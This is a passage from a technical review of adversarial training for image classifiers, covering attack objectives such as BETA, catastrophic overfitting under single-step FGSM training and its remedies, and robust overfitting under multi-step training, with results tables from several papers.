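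Free training is "free" only relative to a slow baseline. *Fast is better than free* (2020) notes that ordinary training on CIFAR-10 can take minutes, while free training takes over ten hours. Reusing gradients can also make training unstable. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that this happened when its method, which trains on clean and adversarial images together, simply recycled the gradients. The suspected cause was a mismatch in batch normalisation, which used different statistics for generating adversarial examples and for training on them.

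### Changing what the adversary maximises

All these methods search for a high cross-entropy loss. Robey, Latorre, Cevher and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) that this is the wrong goal for the attacker. Cross-entropy is a surrogate for the classification error, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise and so has no useful gradient. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is an upper bound on this error. The defender can therefore limit the error by lowering the bound, but the attacker might raise the bound without increasing the error.

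They gave a small example in which even the exact maximum of the loss misses a misclassified point within the budget. A linear classifier has two features and three classes, with scores $(-x_2,\, -x_1,\, x_1)$. The input is (0, −1), the correct class is the first, and the budget is a Euclidean distance of 0.8.

| Perturbation | Scores | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 0) | 0.55 | Correct |
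| (0, 0.8) | (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.97 | Correct |
| (0.57, 0.57) | (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) | 0.92 | Wrong |

The highest cross-entropy is at (0, 0.8), which lowers the correct score without lifting either wrong class above it. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy perfectly would therefore miss the adversarial example in the last row. This can happen only with at least three classes, because with two the cross-entropy depends only on the gap between the scores.

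Robey and colleagues therefore give the two sides different objectives, which makes the game non-zero-sum. For each wrong class $j$, the attacker maximises the negative margin, which is that class's score minus the correct class's score. It then keeps the perturbation with the largest result over all the classes:

$$\max_{j \ne y} \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \left( f_j(x+\delta) - f_y(x+\delta) \right)$$

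The defender still minimises cross-entropy at that perturbation. If the maximum is positive, the perturbation is an adversarial example, and if it is negative, none exists. This holds exactly for the true maximum, but gradient ascent can still miss that maximum in a deep network.

The paper also claims that the usual formulation loses all guarantees about robustness, which is too strong. Any misclassified input has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, so the true robust loss divided by ln 2 is still an upper bound on the share of vulnerable images. But the bound can be loose, and some training may be wasted on images that are already safe.

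The resulting attack, BETA (best targeted attack), is similar to the one that Qin and colleagues used to test networks, but Robey and colleagues also trained networks against BETA. On CIFAR-10, ten-step BETA needs about 90 gradient computations per image, compared with ten for PGD-10. They compared the two on an 18-layer network, using both the checkpoint that did best on held-out data and the final one.

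| Training | Clean (best) | PGD-40 (best) | APGD (best) | PGD-40 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 45.9% | 44.4% | 39.5% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.0% | 43.9% | 41.4% | 42.6% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 45.2% | 44.3% | 45.0% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 49.2% | 45.3% | 48.7% |

With ten steps each, BETA and PGD training reached about the same robust accuracy at their best checkpoints, but BETA's clean accuracy was 1.7 points higher. BETA was clearly more robust at the last checkpoint, where robust overfitting had reduced the robustness of the PGD-trained model but not the BETA-trained one. Compared with PGD-10, BETA with 20 steps gained about one point of robust accuracy under APGD, lost 1.6 points of clean accuracy, and used roughly 18 times as many search gradients.

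When used to test trained networks, BETA reduced accuracy on nine leaderboard models to within 0.2 points of AutoAttack's result in about a fifth of the time. But targeted APGD, which is part of AutoAttack, did at least as well on every model, so these results support targeting each class more than they support BETA. In 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity found gaps between cross-entropy and stronger combinations, which also support the argument about attacks.

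### How good the inner solution needs to be

Solving the inner maximisation better makes the network more robust, up to a point. Qin and colleagues' networks had no robustness after training with two search steps but did well after training with four. On CIFAR-100, Shafahi and colleagues measured 17.1% accuracy under PGD-20 after training with two PGD steps and 22.8% after training with seven.

Beyond that point the gains are small. Using more than four steps barely helped Qin and colleagues' networks, and friendly and free training matched seven-step PGD training while using cruder searches. More thorough searches also tend to lower clean accuracy, as they did in the five-, ten- and 20-step BETA networks, so part of their gain comes from trading clean accuracy for robust accuracy.

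The FGSM experiment shows that using a weaker adversary in the first sixth of training can make the final network more robust. Friendly training is consistent with this, since its adversary also starts weak, but it stops the search early throughout training, so it can't show which stage matters. It seems most likely that the search must be good enough late in training, and that improving it earlier is wasteful or slightly harmful.

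It is less certain how much a weak start helps. Wang et al. and Zhang et al. tested mainly with PGD and score-gap attacks, and found gains of at most a few points at an unchanged budget. Changing only the attack loss can shift robust accuracy by that much, so a stronger test could shrink or remove the gains.

Work from 2025 still uses these methods but does not settle the question. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses free training for all its adversarially trained models, but its subject is how robust models can serve attackers. Robey's *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents the non-zero-sum method again and describes its robustness on CIFAR-10 as competitive, but Robey co-invented the method, so this is not an independent replication.

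## Sudden collapse under single-step adversaries

FGSM training needs two forward and backward passes per weight update, compared with eleven for PGD-10 training. Methods that try to exploit this saving are called fast adversarial training. Plain FGSM training often makes a network robust for several epochs. Then, within a fraction of an epoch, its accuracy under multi-step attacks can fall to almost zero, while its accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises.

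### From label leaking to catastrophic overfitting

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio reported an early sign of this problem in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). Networks trained on FGSM examples could classify new FGSM examples better than clean images, an effect they called label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, and its single step is simple enough that a network can learn to recognise the kind of perturbation each label produces. Mądry and colleagues also found that networks trained with FGSM at large budgets overfitted to its narrow range of perturbations and didn't withstand PGD.

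*SORA* reports an extreme recent case in which a network trained with FGSM on Tiny ImageNet correctly classified 36.6% of clean test images, 88.2% of the same images after an FGSM attack, and 0.01% after a PGD-10 attack. The network had not trained on these images, so the extra accuracy under FGSM must have come from the perturbations.

*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) identified the sudden loss of robustness during training that leaves a network in this state. This loss is now called catastrophic overfitting. The paper also found that starting FGSM from a random point in the box could prevent it.

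### How a single step comes to miss

A made-up example shows what goes wrong. Suppose we follow the loss on one image along the FGSM direction, where $s$ is the size of the step in pixel levels and the budget is 8. Early in training the loss might be a straight line, $0.3 + 0.05s$. FGSM jumps to $s = 8$ and finds a loss of 0.7, the highest on the line. Later the weights may have bent the line into a curve:

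$$L(s) = 0.3 + 0.4s - 0.05s^2$$

The loss now climbs to 1.1 at $s = 4$ and drops back to 0.3 at $s = 8$. FGSM steps past the peak and finds 0.3, while PGD with steps of 2 stops at the peak. The loss measured with FGSM has therefore fallen from 0.7 to 0.3, although the true maximum has risen from 0.7 to 1.1.

This can start a feedback loop. Each weight update lowers the loss at the points FGSM reaches, and one way to do that is to make the loss surface more curved. Once FGSM produces nearly harmless inputs, the updates resemble those of ordinary training, which doesn't keep a network robust. The surface can then become even more curved, so FGSM fails to find high-loss inputs on the next batch too.

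The peak in the middle of the step appears in real networks. *SORA* used several attack budgets to test a CIFAR-10 network that had collapsed under FGSM training with a budget of 8/255.

| Attack budget | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.2% | 0.2% |
| 5/255 | 91.3% | 0.0% |
| 9/255 | 58.1% | 0.0% |
| 13/255 | 49.3% | 0.1% |
| 17/255 | 41.2% | 0.0% |

A step of 3/255 fooled the network far more often than a step of 5/255. On a nearly linear loss surface, a longer step in the same direction should do more damage, as it did on all the robust networks in the comparison. The paper calls this pattern epsilon overfitting, because the network resists perturbations of some sizes and fails against others.

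### The collapse batch by batch

Training logs usually record accuracy once per epoch, which is too coarse to show how the collapse unfolds. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and a budget of 8/255, saving the weights every 100 batches, or about a quarter of an epoch. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in three separate runs. (Wang and colleagues, who used FGSM only early in training, switched to PGD after 20 epochs.)

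Between two neighbouring checkpoints, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also measured the cosine between the FGSM training perturbation and a PGD-10 perturbation. It fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the two went from roughly aligned to orthogonal. In a repeat run with checkpoints every 25 batches, the fall took about 75 batches.

When Pan tested the network with three PGD steps of 2/255, its accuracy seemed to rise to 86%, although ten steps defeated it. Anyone who monitors training with a very short PGD run could therefore mistake the collapse for an improvement.

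The direction of the attack gives a brief warning of collapse. In more detailed records from three runs, the cosine began to fall 200 to 300 batches before PGD-10 accuracy did. Pan smoothed these curves, which can make a sudden drop look more gradual. The warning was shorter in *SORA*'s FGSM run. Two measures of gradient alignment began to drop around batch 3775, and the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated around batch 3825.

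The images don't all become vulnerable at once. Pan attacked the same 1,000 held-out images at every checkpoint, using the same random starts each time. About 16% of the initially robust images became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image did. Before the collapse, the correct class had a smaller lead over the other classes on these images than on the rest. Images became vulnerable in a similar order in a second, independently trained network, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

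### A flat path in the training loss

Pan's next test examined whether the training loss pushes collapsed weights back towards robust ones. It compared the current weights $w$ with a running average $\bar{w}$, which moves 0.05% of the way towards $w$ after every batch. Pan tested networks on the straight line between the two,

$$w(\alpha) = \bar{w} + \alpha(w - \bar{w})$$

and ran the training attack afresh at each point. Six of the 12 pairs of weights came from before the collapse and six from after it.

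On the six paths from after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value, mostly when $\alpha$ passed 0.6 to 0.8. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along all 12 paths, and it was no lower at the collapsed weights than at the average. No barrier of high training loss separated the robust weights from the collapsed ones, and the slope between them was too small to return training to the robust weights.

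The drop in PGD-10 accuracy suggests that the true robust loss rose along the path, even though the FGSM loss stayed flat. Each point on the path had its own FGSM perturbation, and FGSM got worse at finding high losses as the weights approached the collapsed end. The interpolation test therefore shows how a failing search can miss a rise in the inner maximum in a real network.

The 7.5% figure may also understate how much the training loss changed. Pan trained with label smoothing of 0.4, which normally sets the target at 64% for the correct class and 4% for each of the other nine. The lowest possible loss is then about 1.44 instead of zero. If the measured loss included this smoothing and was 1.9, for example, a 7.5% change would be 0.14, almost a third of the distance to the minimum.

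Pan describes the collapse as drift. Where the training loss is flat, noise from random batches moves the weights sideways and nothing brings them back. Pan also argues informally that averaging the weights cancels this drift, but the argument has a gap. If the weights move in independent random steps, their expected squared distance from the start grows in proportion to the number of steps $T$, and that of their average grows about a third as fast. Pan's formula has the average's squared distance shrinking as $1/T$, which would require the displacement from the start at each batch to be independent of the one before, and then the weights themselves wouldn't drift away either.

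### Averaged weights and a reset

The averaged weights stayed robust while the current weights collapsed, keeping 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10. (Without freshly computed batch normalisation statistics, the averaged weights do no better than guessing.) This is partly because the average changes slowly, with 100 batches replacing only about 5% of it. On the straight paths, robustness mostly held until 60% to 80% of the way to the collapsed weights. If the collapsed weights stayed fixed, the average would take roughly five to eight epochs to get that far.

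Delay can't explain every case. Pan examined 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), a comparison of fast methods. In four of these runs, the averaged weights collapsed six to 24 epochs after the current weights did, and in the other seven they never collapsed during the 100 epochs of training.

Pan used the average of the weights as a safeguard. After each epoch, the program measures PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images. If accuracy is more than eight points below its best value, the program replaces the weights with their average. Pan combined this reset with a single-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images.

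Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the safeguard and finished with about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while all four finished above 50% with it. This comparison overstates the effect of the reset, because three of the four protected runs never triggered one. At least one of the two runs that collapsed without the safeguard must therefore have survived with it for another reason. Pan notes that adding measurements to a run changes its random numbers, and therefore which runs collapse.

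A comparison within one run gives better evidence. Pan trained the same network with thresholds of eight and ten points, and the two versions were identical up to epoch 18. The eight-point threshold triggered a reset at the first abnormal epoch, and the network finished with 50.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. With the ten-point threshold, the reset came one epoch later and final accuracy was 7.9%. Resetting at epoch 18 without any trigger gave 50.0%. So a reset can save a run, but the effect of a one-epoch delay is surprisingly large, since an epoch replaces only about 17% of the average.

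The reset failed on plain FGSM training. The network ended with 38.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 37.3% that Pan and Yao obtained from averaged weights without resets. When Pan removed the limit on resets, the safeguard triggered 68 in 100 epochs. Pan attributes this to plain FGSM training pushing the weights steadily in one direction, which moves the average with them. The batch-level record and the interpolation test also came from plain FGSM training, so random drift alone doesn't describe the runs in which Pan measured it, and something must also be pushing the weights.

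### Gradient alignment

Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the collapse to a loss of gradient alignment in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020). They compared the gradient at the clean image with the gradient at a random point $x + \eta$ in the box. When the cosine between the two is near 1, the loss is close to locally linear and a single step works well. They tested the idea with GradAlign, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

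$$\lambda\left(1 - \cos\left(\nabla_x L(x),\; \nabla_x L(x + \eta)\right)\right)$$

GradAlign prevents the collapse in some settings. In *SORA*'s CIFAR-10 comparison with a budget of 8/255, GradAlign raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 42.5%, from 0.0% for plain FGSM training. It failed on PathMNIST, a collection of small images of colorectal tissue, where none of five values of $\lambda$ gave more than 8.7% accuracy under PGD-10. ELLE, which penalises departures from linearity more directly, reached 34.6% on PathMNIST under the stronger AutoAttack. Keeping the loss close to linear therefore still seems to help on PathMNIST, even though GradAlign's way of measuring linearity does not work there.

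Lost alignment explains how a single step fails. It doesn't explain why training bends the surface in the first place.

### Noise, clipping and step size

*Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) changes the random start. The usual version adds noise within the budget, takes an FGSM step and clips the result back to the box, which removes some of the noise. Its method, N-FGSM, uses noise up to twice the budget and skips the clipping. N-FGSM prevents the collapse in many settings where the ordinary random start fails.

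The change makes the perturbations larger as well as more varied. If the noise and the step are independent, the root-mean-square change to a pixel value is about 1.5 times the budget, and the largest is three times. A comparison with plain FGSM therefore doesn't show whether the larger size or the greater variety prevents the collapse.

*SORA* attributes the collapse to steps that are too long and too uniform. Its tests of N-FGSM on PathMNIST fit this explanation. With the noise fixed at twice the budget, shorter steps left the network more robust.

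| Step size, relative to the budget | PGD-10 accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 18.8% |
| 0.75 | 27.6% |
| 0.5 | 37.1% |

A shorter step is less likely to jump over a peak in the loss, but it makes a weaker attack where there is no peak to jump over. On CIFAR-10, cutting the step from the full perturbation budget to half of it lowered PGD-10 accuracy from 48.7% to 39.8%.

The SORA method tries to estimate where the peak is. Let $g$ be the gradient before a step of size $\alpha$, $p$ the signs of its entries, and $g'$ the gradient after the step. If the loss is quadratic along the step and curves downward, its peak is at

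$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1 - p \cdot g' / \|g\|_1}$$

In the made-up example, the slope is 0.4 before a step of 8 and −0.4 after it. The ratio is therefore −1, and the formula correctly gives 8/2 = 4. Like free adversarial training, SORA takes $g'$ from the backward pass for the weight update. That pass comes after the attack, so SORA uses a running average of the ratio from earlier batches. It also replaces the numerator with a constant, caps $\alpha^*$ at twice the budget, and draws a random step between zero and $\alpha^*$ for each pixel value.

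On PathMNIST, removing the estimate of $\alpha^*$ cut PGD-10 accuracy from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random draw barely changed it. On CIFAR-10, $\alpha^*$ stayed at its cap after the first few batches, so the adaptive part of the method did little. SORA's success there must come mostly from its random start and varied steps.

### Easily learned features

In *Catastrophic Overfitting Can Be Induced with Discriminative Non-Robust Features* (2023), Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues looked for a cause in the data. They added faint patterns to training images, with a different pattern for each class. The patterns help to classify the images but aren't enough for robust classification. FGSM training then collapsed at much smaller budgets than usual.

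They concluded that the network combines the easy pattern with other features of the image to gain accuracy, and that this combination makes the loss surface more curved. Because they changed the data deliberately, the experiment is good evidence that features linked to the label can cause a collapse. It is weaker evidence about what causes the collapse in unmodified data, because ordinary photographs contain no planted patterns.

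Results with vision transformers also suggest that the data matter. *SORA* reports single runs in which a small transformer trained with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 had 21.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost the same as the 22.2% from two-step PGD training. On PathMNIST, FGSM training gave 8.0% and two-step PGD training gave 43.1%.

### The comparison with backdoors

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a collapsed network with one that contains a backdoor. In a backdoor attack, someone hides a pattern called a trigger in some training images so that the trained network gives a chosen answer whenever the trigger appears. A related technique makes data "unlearnable" by adding such patterns to every image while leaving the labels correct, so that the network learns the patterns instead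 of the images.

Zhao and colleagues argue that FGSM perturbations become weak triggers for the correct class, and that the network handles them through a separate pathway. This account is close to the original idea of label leaking, and it would explain why a collapsed network classifies FGSM examples so well and still recognises clean images.

They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and added a term to the training loss that pushes new perturbations away from their class average. As printed, the term depends on the weights only through signs, which have no useful derivative, so their code presumably uses an approximation. FGSM training with a random start finished with 0.0% accuracy under AutoAttack without the term and 14.8% with it. Shared class patterns may therefore contribute to the collapse,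 but the term also makes the perturbations more varied, which might help for the same reason noise does.

Other measurements fit the backdoor account less well. Zhao and colleagues found that perturbations computed on a stable network differed clearly between classes, while those from a collapsed network overlapped. They take the overlap as evidence of a separate pathway, but one would expect triggers for different classes to look different. Pan found that the weight changes were spread widely through the network. Restoring the parts that had changed most raised PGD-10 accuracy from 4.3% to only 13.3%, and it had been 40.9% before the collapse. If a separate pathway exists, it probably shares many of its weights with the rest of the network.

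### Which explanations could be true together

Most of these explanations concern different stages of the same process. Easily learned features or class-wide patterns could let the network benefit from a curved loss surface. The curvature would lower gradient alignment and make the loss peak partway along the FGSM step. The FGSM loss would then be too flat for training to move the weights back. Noise, shorter steps and linearity penalties could each interrupt this process.

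If random noise alone moves the weights, as Pan proposes, the network gains nothing from the collapse, whereas the feature and backdoor accounts both imply that it gains something. The rise in clean accuracy and the failure of the reset on plain FGSM training are evidence of a gain, but in Pan's interpolation test the training loss was no lower at the collapsed weights. However, that test began with the averaged weights, which may already have had a lower loss than the current weights did just before the collapse.

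### Causes and accompanying signs

Several measurements change during a collapse without necessarily causing it. In the FGSM run in *SORA*, two of them changed only after FGSM and PGD accuracy had separated: the share of perturbations that lower the loss instead of raising it, and the difference between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. These changes came too late to have started the collapse, though they may help sustain it. A gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy isn't a reliable warning of collapse, since Pan found gaps of 15 points in healthy runs.

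Gradient alignment is more likely to be part of the cause, because it falls before robustness does and penalties that preserve it can prevent the collapse. But alignment alone doesn't show whether a model is robust. In one of Pan's runs, the cosine was still 0.85 at the end of training and PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images was 59%, but accuracy under 50-step PGD on the test set was only 25.6%. Pan suggests that the network had memorised the validation data, but those images weren't in the training set, so this explanation is hard to accept without more evidence.

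### Which remedies hold up

Pan and Yao compared 21 methods by training 18-layer networks with each for 100 epochs, using the same settings and no extra data. The table shows some of the results under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, with CIFAR-10 in the last column. NuAT penalises differences between the outputs on clean and perturbed images, and LIET removes label information during training.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Training time (minutes) |
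|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 33 |
| FGSM, random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 94 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% | 32 |
| ELLE | 32.5% | 21.2% | 18.8% | 49 |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 49 |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 43 |
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 117 |

The best fast methods nearly matched PGD training in less than half the time. Pan and Yao also list PGD training without averaged weights, which reached only 44.3% on CIFAR-10. The fast methods look better than PGD in that comparison, but they used averaging, so the last row of the table is the fairer comparison. LIET did well on all three datasets, but Pan and Yao helped develop it, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. NuAT had the highest CIFAR-10 score of the fast methods but fell far behind on the other two datasets.

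Some collapses don't show up in these figures because Pan and Yao used averaged weights and tested the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images. This is probably why plain FGSM training scored 37.3% here and 0.0% in *SORA*. The variation between runs is a better guide to the risk. ELLE's CIFAR-10 results had a standard deviation of 25 points across three runs, so its average of 32.5% doesn't describe a typical run.

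Pan's method with the reset scored 50.5% on CIFAR-10, 27.2% on CIFAR-100 and 20.5% on Tiny ImageNet under the same attack. No reset occurred in the final runs on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, so those scores come from the underlying training method. Pan chose the penalty strengths separately for each dataset after comparing AutoAttack results. This tuning may partly explain the lead of about half a point over LIET.

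*SORA* tested fast methods on a wider range of datasets and networks, again with AutoAttack. The budget was 8/255 except on TissueMNIST, which contains greyscale images of kidney cells, where it was 3/255. The CIFAR-100 column is for a wide 28-layer network and the others are for an 18-layer one.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | PathMNIST | TissueMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
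| FGSM, random start | 42.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| GradAlign | 42.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% | 15.5% |
| N-FGSM | 44.0% | 23.7% | 1.9% | 48.2% |
| ELLE | 40.6% | 0.7% | 34.6% | 42.7% |
| SORA | 43.8% | 23.8% | 35.5% | 47.1% |
| PGD-2 | 42.3% | 22.3% | 40.8% | 46.8% |
| PGD-10 | 46.2% | 25.2% | 50.7% | 48.6% |

A remedy that works on one dataset can fail completely on another. The random start prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 but not in the other three columns, and N-FGSM did well everywhere except on PathMNIST. ELLE's near-zero score on CIFAR-100 may be a numerical problem, because on wide networks its penalty can become too large for the computer to represent.

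SORA was the only single-step method in the table that avoided collapse in all four columns. But the paper used PathMNIST to choose two of SORA's hyperparameters, so that column isn't an independent test. The choice mattered, because raising the constant in the step-size formula from 0.02 to 0.05 lowered PGD-10 accuracy on PathMNIST from 45.6% to 19.9%. The paper's results also don't support its claim that SORA matches or beats the best fast methods in every setting. On Tiny ImageNet with a wide network, N-FGSM reached 16.6% accuracy under AutoAttack and SORA reached 14.3%.

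Larger budgets make the collapse more likely. MultiGrad, which combines gradients from several random starts, had 36.7% accuracy under PGD-10 on CIFAR-10 when trained and tested with a budget of 12/255, but 0.0% at 16/255. At 16/255, N-FGSM had 29.2% and SORA 27.1%. Accuracy under AutoAttack would probably be lower than these PGD-10 figures.

On PathMNIST, adding a second gradient step improved robustness more than any of the single-step remedies did. PGD-2 training beat SORA by about five points, though it needs three forward and backward passes per update and SORA needs two. But a second step doesn't always prevent collapse, since Qin and colleagues' two-step networks on CIFAR-10 ended with no robustness.

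## Gradual loss of test robustness under multi-step adversaries

Training against PGD usually avoids the sudden collapse, but it often fails more slowly. After a certain point, robust accuracy falls on test images while it keeps rising on training images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, named this robust overfitting. It surprised researchers because ordinary deep networks can usually memorise their training data without doing worse on new data.

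### The turn in the training curves

Rice and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs against PGD-10. They started with a learning rate of 0.1 and divided it by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy jumped after the first learning rate cut, peaked at 56.8% and declined to 48.6%. They found the same pattern on other datasets. "Best" below is the checkpoint with the highest robust test accuracy, and "final" is the average over the last five epochs.

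| Dataset | Budget | Robust (best) | Robust (final) | Clean (best) | Clean (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

Clean accuracy rose slightly on the three smaller datasets, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the loss of robustness. The ImageNet figures are less precise. Rice and colleagues continued training a published network instead of training one from scratch, and its robust accuracy had a standard deviation of about nine points over the last five epochs.

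In the sudden collapse, the training adversary stops finding adversarial examples, and a PGD attack on the training images reveals the failure. In robust overfitting, the adversary still works and the network gets better at resisting it on the training images, so the failure shows up only on images the network hasn't trained on. FGSM training can have both problems. When Rice and colleagues shortened the FGSM step enough to prevent a collapse, robust test accuracy still fell by 6.1 points from its peak.

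Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, argues that catastrophic overfitting, robust overfitting and ordinary overfitting all involve memorising particular training patterns. That may be right, but a stronger training adversary can prevent catastrophic overfitting and doesn't by itself prevent robust overfitting.

### Early stopping

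Stopping training near the peak in test robustness avoids the decline, and it also accounts for much of the apparent progress of newer algorithms over ordinary PGD training. The published accuracy of TRADES, 56.6% under a 20-step PGD attack, came from an early checkpoint. The best checkpoint of ordinary PGD training reached 57.7% under the same attack with the same network architecture. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of training, its accuracy fell to 49.4%.

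Choosing a checkpoint by its test accuracy inflates the reported robust accuracy, but only slightly. Rice and colleagues trained an 18-layer network and used 1,000 held-out training images to decide when to stop. This gave 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint on the test set.

Early stopping has a larger effect than most changes to the adversary. It gained eight points on CIFAR-10, while the FOSC schedule gained about three at most. Comparing two training adversaries is therefore of little use unless both networks stop at comparable stages of training.

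Rice and colleagues tried the usual remedies for overfitting on the 18-layer network. Penalising large weights, masking part of each image (cutout) and blending pairs of images (mixup) all left final robust accuracy between 44.8% and 51.2%, below the result from early stopping. Smoother learning-rate schedules gave smoother accuracy curves with lower peaks, and most still overfitted. Only extra training images clearly improved on early stopping alone, reaching 59.8% robust accuracy at the best checkpoint.

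### Sharp minima and weight perturbation

One explanation concerns how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from a minimum. Suppose the training loss near a minimum is $kw^2/2$, where $w$ is the distance from the minimum and $k$ is the curvature, and the test loss has the same shape but its minimum is 0.1 away. The test loss at the training minimum is $0.005k$, which is 0.01 when $k = 2$ and 1 when $k = 200$. Weights at a sharp minimum can therefore do well on the training images and badly on new ones.

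Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, measured how sharply the loss changes as a network's weights move in random directions, recomputing the PGD perturbations at each point. Earlier studies had found no clear pattern, but they reused the perturbations from the original weights, which underestimates the loss elsewhere. With recomputed perturbations, the loss surface on CIFAR-10 was flat until test robustness peaked at epoch 103, then grew sharper as the gap between training and test robustness widened.

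They tested the explanation with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which adds a second inner maximisation, this time over the weights:

$$\min_{w} \; \max_{\|v_l\| \le \gamma \|w_l\|} \; \rho(w + v)$$

Here $\rho$ is the robust loss, and $v_l$ is the change to the weights $w_l$ of layer $l$. The constant $\gamma$ limits the size of $v_l$ relative to that of $w_l$, and is typically between 0.1% and 1%. For each batch, AWP computes PGD examples as usual and moves the weights one step in the direction that raises the loss. It then computes the gradient at the changed weights and applies the resulting update to the original ones. AWP adds about 8% to training time.

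With an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, AWP raised final accuracy under PGD-20 from 44.4% to 54.7%. At a smaller $\gamma$, it raised the best checkpoint's accuracy from 52.8% to 55.4%. On SVHN, it raised both the final and best accuracy, but accuracy still fell by 3.3 points after the peak.

Flatness alone doesn't explain these gains. Among the methods Wu and colleagues compared, early stopping produced the flattest loss surface but not the most robust network. Training with large random weight perturbations also flattened the surface without improving test robustness. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes AWP's gain mainly to suppressing robust overfitting, and reports that large weight perturbations lower the robustness of even the best checkpoint.

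The sharpness may also partly result from memorisation, since once a network has memorised its training images, their loss is very low and most changes to the weights will raise it. The theory doesn't explain why adversarial training leads to sharp minima that hurt test accuracy when ordinary training mostly doesn't.

### Label noise

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, trace the loss of test robustness to the labels. A perturbation can make an image more ambiguous, but training keeps the original label. Suppose "cat" is the right label for 90% of many similar perturbed cat images. Labelling them all "cat" makes 10% of the labels wrong, and the network can fit those only by memorising them.

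They derived a lower bound on the share of wrong labels, $p_e$, for a single gradient step of Euclidean length $\epsilon$ against an ideal classifier. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

$$p_e \ge \frac{\epsilon}{2}(1 - q)\frac{\sigma_m}{L} - \frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\sigma_M$$

Here $q$ is the average probability that a clean image's label is correct, $L$ limits how fast the correct class's probability changes, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are the smallest and largest curvatures of that probability. For small budgets, the bound grows with the budget and with the ambiguity of the clean images. But if every clean image is unambiguous, $q$ is 1 and the bound is negative, which makes it vacuous. The bound also assumes that the probability curves upward in every direction.

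The experiments are more persuasive than the bound. Dong and colleagues perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained network and a budget of 16/255. They then used standard training to fit a new network to these images, and it clearly overfitted. Networks trained on the clean images or on images with strong Gaussian noise did not. Perturbations that mislead a classifier can therefore cause overfitting even when they stay fixed during training.

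The proposed remedy corrects the labels by first training a network adversarially, then using its predictions on the perturbed images as part of the labels for a second network. On CIFAR-10, the new label was 80% prediction and 20% original label. If an image is labelled "cat" and the first network gives that class a probability of 0.6, the corrected label gives it 0.68. This cut the decline in accuracy under AutoAttack from 5.93 points to 0.25 and raised the best checkpoint's accuracy from 47.4% to 49.1%.

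Label noise would also explain why clean accuracy hardly falls. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports that when a network fits randomly wrong labels, its error under PGD rises much faster than its error on clean images. However, softer labels also discourage overconfident predictions in general, so their success doesn't establish that wrong labels were the cause. Label noise also doesn't explain the timing, because the labels don't get worse when the learning rate drops.

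### An imbalance between the network and the adversary

The timing is central to the explanation in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023). Ordinary training hardly overfits, so the paper argues that the cause is probably what adversarial training adds, an adversary that responds to the network. In this account, the network can't fit the fine details that the adversary exploits while the learning rate is high, and the two stay in balance. A lower rate lets the network memorise those details, and the adversary can no longer counter it on the training images.

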